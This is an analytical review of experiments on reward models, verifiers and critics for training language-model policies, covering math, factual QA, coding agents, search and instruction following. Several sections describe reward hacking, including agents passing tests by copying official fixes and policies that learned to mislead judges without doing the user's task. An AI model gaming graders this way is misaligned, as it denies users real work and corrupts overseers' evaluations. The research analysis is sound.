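General-verifier produced good policies for Huang and colleagues but ruined one in a later experiment. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) wanted policies to produce answers that can be written in many equivalent ways, such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. They built a training set of 248,748 problems with such answers, the Principia Collection, and used three verifiers to train the base version of Qwen3-4B: General-verifier, Hugging Face's rule-based program, and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open reasoning model from OpenAI. The scores are averages over eight test sets.

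| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR (mostly simple answers) | Trained on Principia (complex answers) |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| Rules | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered when answers were simple. When they were complex, the policy trained with general-verifier ended up worse than it began, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 12.5 to 0.42. Learning little from training would not explain so large a drop, so the policy seems likely to have exploited the verifier. But Aggarwal and colleagues publish only final scores for these runs, so readers cannot tell when the decline began or what the policy was writing by then.

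They also had people label 168 answers on which the rules and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. General-verifier was right on 82.74% of these and GPT-OSS-120B on 95.24%, and Aggarwal and colleagues infer that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. Their precision and recall figures imply that each verifier accepted 69 of the right answers, but that general-verifier, the more harmful of the two, also accepted about 14 wrong ones, compared with only 2 for GPT-OSS-120B.

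The rules agreed with the human labels on only 5.95% of these answers, yet training with them produced a better policy than training with general-verifier. The figure is low because the researchers chose answers on which the rules and o3 disagreed, and o3 was right on the other 94.05%. It therefore doesn't measure the rules' accuracy on ordinary answers. The policy results are still consistent with the different mistakes that the rules and general-verifier made. The rules probably rejected many right answers and slowed learning, while general-verifier rewarded wrong ones.

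Both general-verifier and GPT-OSS-120B reason before they decide, so this experiment compares a weak reasoning verifier with a strong one. The same paper also compares reasoning reward models with scalar ones, which most of the earlier experiments do not. It introduces a method in which a reasoning reward model ranks several answers. Aggarwal and colleagues report that this method trained better policies than scalar reward models did in mathematics, physics and instruction following. How much of that advantage comes from reasoning depends on how closely the scalar models matched the reasoning model in base model and training data. Aggarwal and colleagues also report that a reward model trained on the current policy's answers beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which they had only prompted.

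### Factual questions: judging sentence by sentence

For open factual questions, a verifier often has documents to consult but no answer key, and the documents can mislead it. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a document that correctly dates the publication of the novel *1984* to 1949. An answer that Orwell wrote the novel in 1949 seems to match the document, but he wrote it in 1948. Ma and colleagues therefore distinguish an answer's faithfulness to the documents from its correctness.

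For each sentence of an answer, the thinking-supervised reward model (TRM) judges whether it is faithful to the documents, explains what this implies for its correctness, and then judges whether it is correct. The training data were 93,322 sentences from a Tencent search engine, 87% of them correct. Annotators labelled each sentence for faithfulness and correctness, and wrote a short reason for each correctness label. The model first learned to imitate these judgments, which is a form of critique supervision.

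The table compares it with simpler models on 214 test queries. F1 here measures how well a model finds incorrect sentences, and the last column shows how often each model identified the worst answer to a query.

| Reward model | F1, incorrect sentences | Worst answer found |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Correctness of each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Faithfulness and correctness, no reasoning | 0.324 | 34.8% |
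| TRM | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| TRM with reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Judging single sentences helped far more than adding the reasoning. All the models remain weak, since a random guess among the four answers to each query would find the worst one about a quarter of the time. When Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward only the final verdict on correctness, both measures fell below those of the model trained by imitation alone. Both improved only after they added a reward for faithfulness and an extra reward for catching errors, which are rare in the data.

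A reward for correctness alone would encourage short, safe answers, because an answer that says little contains few mistakes. Ma and colleagues therefore added a preference model, which compares each new answer with one that TRM had rated fully correct. The reward for sentence k of answer i is

r(i, k) = TRM(i, k) + β · Prefer(i)

where every sentence of an answer receives the same preference score and β sets its weight. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with GRPO on this sum and on each part separately. The evaluation used 94 difficult Tencent queries and 100 queries from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset, with GPT-4.1 as the judge of correctness.

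| Reward | Tencent: fully correct answers | Tencent: average share of correct sentences | CRUD: fully correct answers | CRUD: average share of correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 48 of 94 | 88.76% | 66 of 100 | 90.75% |
| Preference model | 53 | 86.72% | 76 | 91.82% |
| TRM | 50 | 88.78% | 84 | 89.45% |
| Both | 59 | 91.58% | 86 | 94.89% |

TRM alone hardly changed the results on the Tencent queries. On CRUD it produced 18 more fully correct answers, yet the average share of correct sentences fell. This is possible only if the remaining answers became much worse, with their share of correct sentences dropping from about 73% to 34%, as calculated from the reported figures. Shorter answers would lower the share, because one mistake counts for more among three sentences than among ten. That would fit the researchers' worry about short answers, though they don't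 report lengths.

The combined reward was best on every measure. It also did better than the preference model alone when answers to the Tencent queries were compared for usefulness with those of the initial policy, with 43 wins and 20 losses against 34 and 28. The paper's claimed 30.3% improvement in correctness is the rise from the initial policy's 66 fully correct answers on CRUD to 86. Compared with the preference model alone, adding TRM produced 10 more fully correct answers on CRUD and 6 more on the Tencent queries. These gains are encouraging, but with test sets of this size they could partly be chance.

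Ma and colleagues did not train a policy with the simpler sentence-level models. A reward for correct sentences seems to help alongside a preference model, but the model without reasoning was nearly as accurate and might have had the same effect. The evidence is also weaker than in mathematics because GPT-4.1 had to find the factual errors in CRUD itself, although it received examples of known mistakes for the Tencent queries.

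### Predicting the reward instead of giving it

In all these experiments, a policy that fools the text-writing model earns a higher reward. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model as a value model instead, so fooling it doesn't raise the reward. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a value model takes an unfinished one and predicts the average reward the current policy will get by continuing it. If the policy would solve the problem in three out of ten attempts from that point, the correct value is 0.3. A better policy would have a higher value at the same point, whereas the reward for a given answer doesn't depend on which policy wrote it.

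PPO uses the value model to assign credit to the parts of an answer. (Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this model the "critic", but it has nothing to do with written critiques.) In Shan and colleagues' version, the advantage of each part is the final reward minus the value predicted just before that part. In their example, the predicted value was 0.6 after a correct beginning and 0.1 after a conceptual error. If the final answer is wrong, the reward is 0, so the step with the error gets an advantage of −0.6 and the steps after it get −0.1, before rescaling. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

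A wrong value makes training noisier, but on average it doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. Let b be the value predicted at a point s, before the policy chooses its next words a. Its average effect on the policy's update is proportional to

b · Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b · ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b · ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible continuations always add up to 1. The reward itself still comes from checking the final answer. So the value model cannot create a false reward, though the policy could still exploit a flaw in the answer check.

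Ordinary value models output a number immediately. GenAC, the method of Shan and colleagues, has the value model reason first and then give a whole number from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10. The prompt also states the policy's size and its recent average reward. The value model first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5 and then learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

1 − (r − v)²

where v is the predicted value and r the actual reward of the finished answer. A prediction of 0.7 earns 0.91 if the answer turns out right and 0.51 if it turns out wrong. The average is highest when the prediction equals the true chance of success, but nothing checks the reasoning itself.

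Shan and colleagues tested the accuracy of these predictions on 14,190 unfinished solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base. They had the policy complete each one 16 times and used the share of successes as the true value. On problems like those in training, the mean squared error was 0.0666 for the scalar value model and 0.0531 for GenAC's, or typical errors of about 26 and 23 percentage points. The gap was wider on unfamiliar problems. On AIME 2024, the scalar model's error was 0.0524 and GenAC's was 0.0249. GenAC's value model also became more accurate with size, while the scalar model did not. GPT-5 did worse when prompted without training for the task, with an error of 0.129, presumably because it could solve the problems but couldn't predict how often this policy would.

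Shan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps with four methods that differ in how they estimate advantages. RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each answer with the average of the others, and VC-PPO is a form of PPO with a scalar value model. The scores are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Value model | Main run | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 50.22% | 49.96% |
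| RLOO | None | 49.93% | – |
| VC-PPO | Scalar | 50.39% | 50.85% |
| GenAC | Reasons before predicting | 51.90% | – |

GenAC had the best result, and its lead grew during training. But Shan and colleagues ran it only once, and the best of the three VC-PPO runs reached 51.23%, 0.67 points lower. The VC-PPO runs differed from each other by up to 0.84 points. GenAC's lead over their mean also comes almost entirely from two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the other four benchmarks, it scored between half a point lower and 0.3 points higher. GenAC most likely gives a real but modest improvement, which a few more runs could confirm.

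The comparison with VC-PPO is close to a fair test of whether reasoning helps, since both value models come from the same family and are used to train the same policy. However, GenAC's value model learned from GPT-5's explanations and predicts one value per passage of about 120 tokens, while VC-PPO's predicts one per token. The researchers estimate that GenAC needs about twice as much computation as VC-PPO and 4.5 times as much as GRPO. They did not test whether GRPO or VC-PPO would match GenAC with the same amount of computation.

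## Coding and search agents: critics where tests or final answers are not enough

A coding policy can train on test results, much as a mathematics policy trains on an answer key. Like mathematics verifiers, tests sometimes reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes reward hacking in the second kind of error. For example, an agent might find the official fix online and submit it, passing every test without solving the problem itself.

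A reward model could help where tests are missing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) notes that comprehensive test suites are hard to obtain for real repositories, and that CodeRL used a model's predictions of correctness as a reward in 2022. A reward model could also help when every attempt at a hard task fails. The attempts then all receive the same reward, which leaves GRPO without a training signal, and a reward model could break the tie by giving partial credit.

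A critic could also judge single steps. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, point out that an agent can call the same tool repeatedly, or introduce a bug and repair it later, and still earn full reward. Another might write a useful script to reproduce the problem but earn nothing because of one slip at the end.

### SWE-RM: equal at selection, far apart in training

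Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model that judges software agents without running their code. It reads the agent's trajectory, which is the full record of its actions and the tools' responses, along with the final patch. It then outputs one word, YES or NO, and the score is

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

SWE-RM is therefore a verdict-only model and writes no critique. A single output word keeps it fast on trajectories of up to 256,000 tokens.

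In an early experiment, Shum and colleagues compared two such models, verifiers A and B. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, human-checked software issues, best-of-32 selection with verifier A raised the share of solved issues by 4.7 percentage points, and selection with B raised it by 4.5. When the verifiers were used as training rewards, however, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while the run with B became unstable and collapsed.

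Shum and colleagues explain this with two measures that selection hardly tests. The first is AUC, the probability that a verifier scores a random successful trajectory above a random failed one. A's AUC was higher by 0.095, so it ordered about 10 more of every 100 such pairs correctly. The second is calibration, or how well the scores match the real chance of success. If only 60% of the trajectories with scores near 0.9 are successful, the scores there are 0.3 too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over ten ranges of scores:

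ECE = Σ (share of trajectories in the range) · |success rate − average score|

A's error was about a third of B's.

AUC is relevant because training, unlike selection, uses every score. But Shum and colleagues computed it over trajectories from all tasks together, while their training algorithm, GSPO, compares only attempts at the same task. GSPO is related to GRPO and uses the same formula for advantages. A verifier that only separated easy tasks from hard ones would have a good AUC but be useless as a reward.

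The role of calibration is less clear. If a verifier added 0.3 to every score, its calibration error would change but every advantage would stay the same. The claim in the paper's appendix that poor calibration always makes the policy's updates more variable is wrong, because halving every score of a well-calibrated model would worsen its calibration but make the updates less variable. Irregular errors, which change the order of attempts or the gaps between them, are more likely to harm training.

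The two verifiers also had different training data. Both learned from 20,000 trajectories, but A's came from several agents and datasets, with two successes for every failure. B's came from one dataset and one agent, which was not from the policy's model family (Qwen), with four failures for every success. B may have failed because the policy's attempts were unlike its training data. In a separate test, changing the ratio from two successes per failure to four failures per success raised the calibration error from 0.080 to 0.185 but barely changed AUC (from 0.805 to 0.789). Training policies with the two verifiers from that test would have come close to isolating the effect of calibration, but the paper includes no such runs.

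The final SWE-RM learned from about 100,000 trajectories. Shum and colleagues combined its score with the tests as follows:

r = 1 + s if the patch passes the tests

r = s if it fails them

r = −0.5 + s if the agent does not finish

Suppose four finished attempts all fail the tests, and SWE-RM gives them scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. With tests alone, every advantage is zero. With the combined reward, the advantages are −0.73, −0.73, −0.24 and 1.70, so the policy learns to favor the failed attempt with the highest score. Since s lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt can never receive a higher reward than a successful one. This limits the harm SWE-RM can do, but it also means SWE-RM can soften a mistaken test result but not reverse it.

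The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by policies that all started from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The paper gives exact SWE-bench Verified scores for only two of the runs.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 54.8 | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
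| SWE-RM alone | – | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 51.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model alone | – | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward gave the best results on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with it solved 15 more of the 500 issues than the agent trained with tests alone, with one run reported for each. SWE-RM alone worked about as well as tests alone, which is impressive for a model that runs no code. The poorly calibrated reward model did much worse, but it was trained on only 5,000 trajectories, so calibration is again only one possible cause.

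The contrast between verifiers A and B is a reason for caution about the evidence from dialogue, where researchers tested Critique-out-Loud and Critic-RM only by selection. Because A and B both give only verdicts, comparing them can't show whether a written critique would have improved B's AUC or calibration.

### CriticSearch: judging each search afterwards

*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a critic that does write an analysis. The policies answer questions that require several facts, and can search Wikipedia up to four times before answering. A reward for the final answer gives every search in an attempt the same credit, even if some were redundant. So after each attempt, the critic reads the whole trajectory and the correct answer, analyses the searches, and scores each one 1 or 0. The critic is an ordinary instruction-following model with no training for this task.

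The advantage of search t combines the critic's marks with the usual GRPO advantage of the whole attempt:

A(t) = α · mark(t) / (sum of marks) + (1 − α) · A(attempt)

The best value of α was 0.25. Suppose an attempt with an advantage of 0.8 contains three searches, marked 1, 0 and 1. The two useful searches get 0.725 and the redundant one gets 0.6. If the attempt were wrong and had an advantage of −0.8, the useful searches would get −0.475 and the redundant one −0.6. The critic adjusts how strongly each search counts, but the final answer still has the larger effect.

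Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 policies of two sizes with no critic, a critic the same size as the policy, or a larger Qwen3 critic with 30 billion parameters. The scores are percentages of answers that match exactly, and the larger critic's averages are calculated from the four benchmarks.

| Policy | Critic | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
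| 3B | None | 38.1 | 39.0 | 14.1 | 32.8 | 31.0 |
| 3B | 3B | 41.4 | 40.9 | 18.0 | 36.8 | 34.3 |
| 3B | 30B | 41.9 | 42.4 | 18.6 | 43.2 | 36.5 |
| 7B | None | 41.8 | 40.0 | 18.7 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
| 7B | 7B | 44.2 | 42.8 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 38.4 |
| 7B | 30B | 46.1 | 43.2 | 20.5 | 40.8 | 37.7 |

The small critic helped on every benchmark. Contrary to the paper's claim, the larger critic raised the average further only for the 3B policy. For the 7B policy, the average fell from 38.4 to 37.7 because of Bamboogle, a benchmark with only 125 questions. With the larger critic, the 7B policy answered eight fewer of those questions correctly, while the 3B policy answered eight more. On the other three benchmarks, the larger critic added about one point for both policies, so a better critic probably helps a little.

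Without the critic, training collapsed after about 400 of the planned 800 steps, and Zhang and colleagues evaluated the last checkpoint before a collapse. Part of the critic's benefit may therefore come from longer training, which a lower learning rate or another stabilizing measure might also have allowed. The paper's claimed 16.7% improvement for the 3B policy is more misleading, because it compares CriticSearch with StepSearch, an earlier method that averaged 29.4. The researchers' own run without a critic scored 31.0, so some of that improvement came from the rest of their setup.

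A check of the critic's accuracy compared several critics' marks with human marks on 20 trajectories. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people about 80% of the time. The 30-billion-parameter critic matched the human marks more closely than the 7B critic, and using the final answer's reward as the mark for every search was the least accurate method. Each trajectory had at most four searches, so the check covered no more than 80, too few to measure small differences between critics. All 20 trajectories also came from a finished policy trained with another method, so the check can't show whether the critic stayed accurate as the policy trained with it changed.

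When the critic wasn't shown the correct answer, the 7B policy still averaged 36.6, compared with 35.3 for the run with no critic. Zhang and colleagues did not try a critic that gives only the marks, so the improvement may come from judging each search, and the written analysis may add nothing.

### Why a useful critique is not yet a useful reward

Much of the work on critics for code measures whether critiques help someone find or repair mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that comments on code for human reviewers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and rated critiques of the code, and OpenAI trained the model on those ratings. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made, contractors preferred CriticGPT's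 critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and the critiques that caught more real bugs tended to contain more false ones. A human reviewer can dismiss a false alarm, and the contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments. Nobody removes false alarms during policy training, so an imaginary bug lowers the reward of a correct program. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between catching real bugs and reporting false ones would be best for RLHF. They thought the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without the critic's help, but considered it too expensive. They also warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

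In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured revision directly. Their method, CTRL, rewards a critic when a fixed model uses its critique to write a program that passes the tests. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the fixed model solved 7.88% at the first attempt, 11.76% after one revision with the trained critic, and 16.24% after five. The critic learned in two stages, first by imitating critiques written with knowledge of the test results and then by reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues also measured how well it told passing programs from failing ones:

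| Critic | Problems solved after one revision | F1, passing or failing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.36% | 61.19 |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 68.55 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 69.10 |

Imitation training improved the critic's judgment but did not make its critiques more helpful for revision. Reinforcement learning then made the critiques much more helpful but hardly changed the critic's judgment. The two abilities can therefore improve separately, and a reward depends on judgment.

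A critic's feedback can improve programs without helping to rank them. Suppose a critic responds to every program with the same advice, to check what happens when a list is empty. If mishandling empty lists is a common bug, many revisions will succeed. But right and wrong programs receive the same critique, so it provides no basis for scoring one above another.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found a related problem in mathematics. They tried three rewards based on the revised answer. Each made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind. Their remedy is to reward the critic first for correct judgments alone, then for both correct judgments and successful revisions.

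CTRL's critic judged 64.3% of JudgeBench pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests it has some value as a reward model, but Xie and colleagues never trained the model that writes the programs, so that model had no opportunity to learn which mistakes the critic overlooks.

### Critique-writing judges for code in 2026

A limited search found no 2026 experiment comparing two matched coding policies, one trained by reinforcement learning with a critique-writing reward model and the other with only tests or a scalar reward model. The best earlier evidence on code is RM-NLHF's gain on HumanEval+, which came from selecting programs rather than training a policy.

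Huang, Yang and colleagues come closest. Their agent proposes several next steps, and a reasoning model picks the best using four written criteria, such as avoiding errors and gaining useful information. They keep a trajectory only if it passes the tests, and fine-tune a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 such trajectories. They report that this model solved more of SWE-bench Verified than one fine-tuned on trajectories filtered by tests alone. However, the reasoning model could consult the official fix while choosing steps, so it may have steered the agent toward the solution. In addition, the fine-tuned model learned by imitating trajectories, not by optimizing the reasoning model's scores.

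*Critique-Coder* (2025) trains the policy itself to judge solutions, as an extra task alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. This combination scored 2.4 points higher on LiveCodeBench than ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Training only on critiques did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

*SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to explain its judgment of a trajectory before giving a verdict. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after it imitated explanations by GPT-5.5, and to 78% after reinforcement learning with outcome supervision. Since 66% of the test trajectories were successful, a model that always predicted success would also have scored 66%. The final version still accepted 36% of failed trajectories, so if a policy failed a task eight times, the model would reward about three of those attempts.

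Hu and Chong leave its use as a reward to future work. SWE-Critix and SWE-RM started from versions of the same Qwen3 model, and each learned from roughly 100,000 trajectories. Retraining both on the same data and using each to train a policy would come close to the missing comparison.

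## Reasoning judges against verdict-only judges with gpt-oss-120b as the standard

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu et al., Meta and Yale, March 2026) makes the comparison that is missing for code, but for general instruction following. The team trained verdict-only judges and reasoning judges (their name for critique-writing reward models) on the labels of one reference judge, then used both kinds to train the same policies. Policies trained with the larger reasoning judges earned far higher scores from the reference judge, but they did so by learning to mislead it.

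### Two kinds of judge, one source of labels

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, the open OpenAI model that Aggarwal and colleagues used as a verifier. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. The verdict-only judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b wrote before each score, then trained with GRPO to agree with its scores.

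Liu and colleagues prompted the judges to check whether an answer was written to manipulate its score, and to rate any that was very poorly. They added such safeguards after seeing manipulative answers in preliminary runs.

They measured a judge's agreement with the reference judge by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

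They multiply alpha by 100, so a perfect match scores 100 and random scoring about 0. A common version for numerical scores measures disagreement as the average squared difference between scores. If a judge is always one point off, its average squared difference is 1. If randomly matched scores would have an average squared difference of 8, alpha is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 on this scale.

The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policy's answers to test prompts throughout training, so the experiment has score curves that most of the earlier comparisons lack.

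### Curves that fell and curves that kept rising

Most policies trained with verdict-only judges eventually got a 9, the highest possible score, from their training judge. Their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell steeply. This happened with judges of every size and with all three policies, so it is unlikely to be chance. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, much as Gao and colleagues found with larger scalar models.

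A KL penalty did not prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues tried four weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and the reference score fell similarly each time.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got nearly the highest score from their training judges. But the reference judge's scores kept rising as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The policy runs with RM-NLHF, EnGRICH and CE-RM-4B lasted only 100 to 250 steps, far too few for such a change to appear, although steps are only roughly comparable between experiments.

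Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge (1.7 billion parameters), however, got worse by the reference standard as training went on. They still peaked higher and declined less than policies trained with the verdict-only judge of the same size.

Agreement with the reference judge could not have predicted these outcomes:

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score late in training |
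|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only, 14B | 87.82 | Falls |
| Verdict-only, 14B, with rubrics | 89.72 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.94 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.34 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 4B, no imitation of the reference | 85.10 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 8B, no imitation of the reference | 85.99 | Falls |

The 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge agreed more with the reference judge than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but trained worse policies. The two closest scores in the table, 85.94 and 85.99, belong to reasoning judges whose policies changed in opposite directions.

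### Learning from the reference judge's reasoning

For each answer in the training data, verdict-only judges received just a one-digit score from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, while reasoning judges also received the reasoning behind it. The reasoning judges therefore learned much more about how gpt-oss-120b evaluates answers, so the comparison combines the effect of reasoning before scoring with the effect of this extra information.

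Liu and colleagues tested how much the extra information mattered by training 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges with GRPO alone. These judges still reasoned before scoring, but they learned only from whether their scores were right. Agreement fell by 0.8 points for the smaller judge and 3.4 for the larger one. The policies trained with them overoptimized, as with verdict-only judges, so reasoning before scoring was not enough to prevent this in this setup. Raychev and colleagues, who found that verdict-only judges usually produced better policies, also trained their reasoning judges on outcomes alone.

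An ordinary Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason but not fine-tuned as a judge, also helped little. Its scores for the policies soon rose, but the reference judge's scores rose only slightly.

The imitation stage may have helped by teaching the judges sounder reasoning, which would be useful whatever the standard, or by teaching them the particular preferences and blind spots of gpt-oss-120b. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the same model wrote the reasoning and graded the policies. Ankner and colleagues had the same problem with their 405-billion-parameter model.

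Reasoning from another strong model would have been a useful control. Liu and colleagues could also have trained a judge to give its score first, then the reference judge's reasoning. That judge would have learned from the same text but could not have used any reasoning to reach its score.

### Longer reasoning and ready-made rubrics

gpt-oss-120b can reason with low, medium or high effort, and the reasoning judges described so far imitated its high-effort reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained two more 8-billion-parameter judges on its shorter reasoning. They used only the examples on which the shorter reasoning led to the same score as high effort.

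| Effort | Average length of the judge's reasoning | Agreement | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.88 | 125,000 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 85.99 | 165,000 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.34 | 164,000 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge got high scores from it sooner and overoptimized more severely. Policies trained with the medium-effort judge were stronger, especially those starting from Qwen2.5, but on average they did not match those trained with the high-effort judge. The low-effort judge may be weaker partly because it was trained on about a quarter fewer examples, and probably on easier ones, since brief and long reasoning are more likely to agree when an answer is easy to score.

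Rubrics took less compute to make use of the reference judge's knowledge. For each prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of points to look for, and the 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge received this list during its own training and during policy training. The rubrics raised an untrained Qwen3-14B's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.73 to 60.90, but raised the fine-tuned judge's agreement only from 87.82 to 89.72. Although the fine-tuned judge with rubrics agreed slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, the policies trained with it still overoptimized.

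One possible reason is that a rubric written from the prompt cannot cover every way an answer might be bad. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case from medical questions, where the training judge applied the rubrics well. A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. The policy had improved on what the rubrics covered and got worse in other respects. Liu and colleagues did not examine whether their rubric-guided judge failed for this reason or because it applied good rubrics badly.

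### Pairwise judges and the group win rate

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to choose the better of two answers. The reasoning judge picked the same answer as gpt-oss-120b in 94.8% of cases and the verdict-only judge in 90.0%. To get a reward for each answer in a GRPO group of G answers, they used its win rate against the others:

r(yᵢ) = (number of other answers that yᵢ beats) / (G − 1)

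Suppose a group has four answers. A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Then A, B and C each get a reward of 2/3 and D gets 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of 0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. The double-elimination tournament used for RM-NLHF and EnGRICH would have ranked A, B and C relative to each other, although the judge's verdicts give no basis for doing so.

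As with the tournament, if the judge gives one verdict per pair, the average reward in a group is always 1/2, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. (The paper gives the average as zero, which is true only after GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward.) To track progress, Liu and colleagues had the judges compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's at intervals.

As before, the policy trained with the reasoning judge did well by the reference standard, while the one trained with the verdict-only judge overoptimized severely. Training took about six times as long as with pointwise judges, so the team tested only one policy, the Llama model, and one size of judge.

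### What earned the high scores

Liu and colleagues then read the answers that produced the rising scores. The policies had learned to mislead a judge about the quality of their answers. In about 100 inspected answers, one policy did this without carrying out the user's request.

The steep rise after 700 to 1,000 steps probably began when the policies learned this strategy. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's prompt several times to target it, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

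The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. On the second version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compared the answers of two trained Llama policies with those of a fixed baseline model. The table gives the benchmark's style-corrected scores.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
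| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Both policies scored higher than Gemini 2.5 on creative writing. On both sets, the policy trained with the pairwise judge almost matched o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Without the style correction, that policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than every other model listed. The policies trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the different starting models.

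These scores weaken the evidence from other experiments that rely on Arena-Hard, such as the large creative writing gain with CE-RM-4B and RM-NLHF's lead over outcome supervision. Nothing suggests that those policies used the same strategy, and their runs were much shorter. But a high Arena-Hard score is no longer strong evidence of good writing unless people have read the answers. This problem does not affect EnGRICH's lead on IFEval.

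### A better policy by a standard that failed

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored well with the reference judge at the end of training, but their answers were worthless to users because they persuaded the judge without doing the task. The standard was at fault, since gpt-oss-120b could no longer tell good answers from misleading ones. This is an extreme case of the limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledged when they used a model as the reference judge.

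In this experiment, a fall in the reference judge's scores is easier to trust than a rise. Its scores fell under verdict-only training, so it evidently did not overrate the same answers as the training judge, and the finding that verdict-only judges led to overoptimization holds. When its scores rose along with the training judge's, the policy might have been improving or might have found a weakness that both judges shared, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

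For the same reason, the runs with the smallest judges may be the best evidence of a real benefit. The reference judge detected the decline in both runs, so the higher peak score it gave the policy trained with the reasoning judge is more credible than the late scores it gave policies trained with larger judges. However, the benefit was temporary, and that reasoning judge had also learned from the reference judge's reasoning.

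The ablations also need to be reinterpreted, because they rank the judges by the same reference scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning and access to the reference judge's reasoning are important for training strong policies. Given what the strongest policies wrote, these features may help partly because a judge that closely imitates gpt-oss-120b trains policies that are better at misleading gpt-oss-120b. The paper doesn't describe the answers of the policies trained with the medium-effort judge, so readers can't tell whether those answers actually improved.

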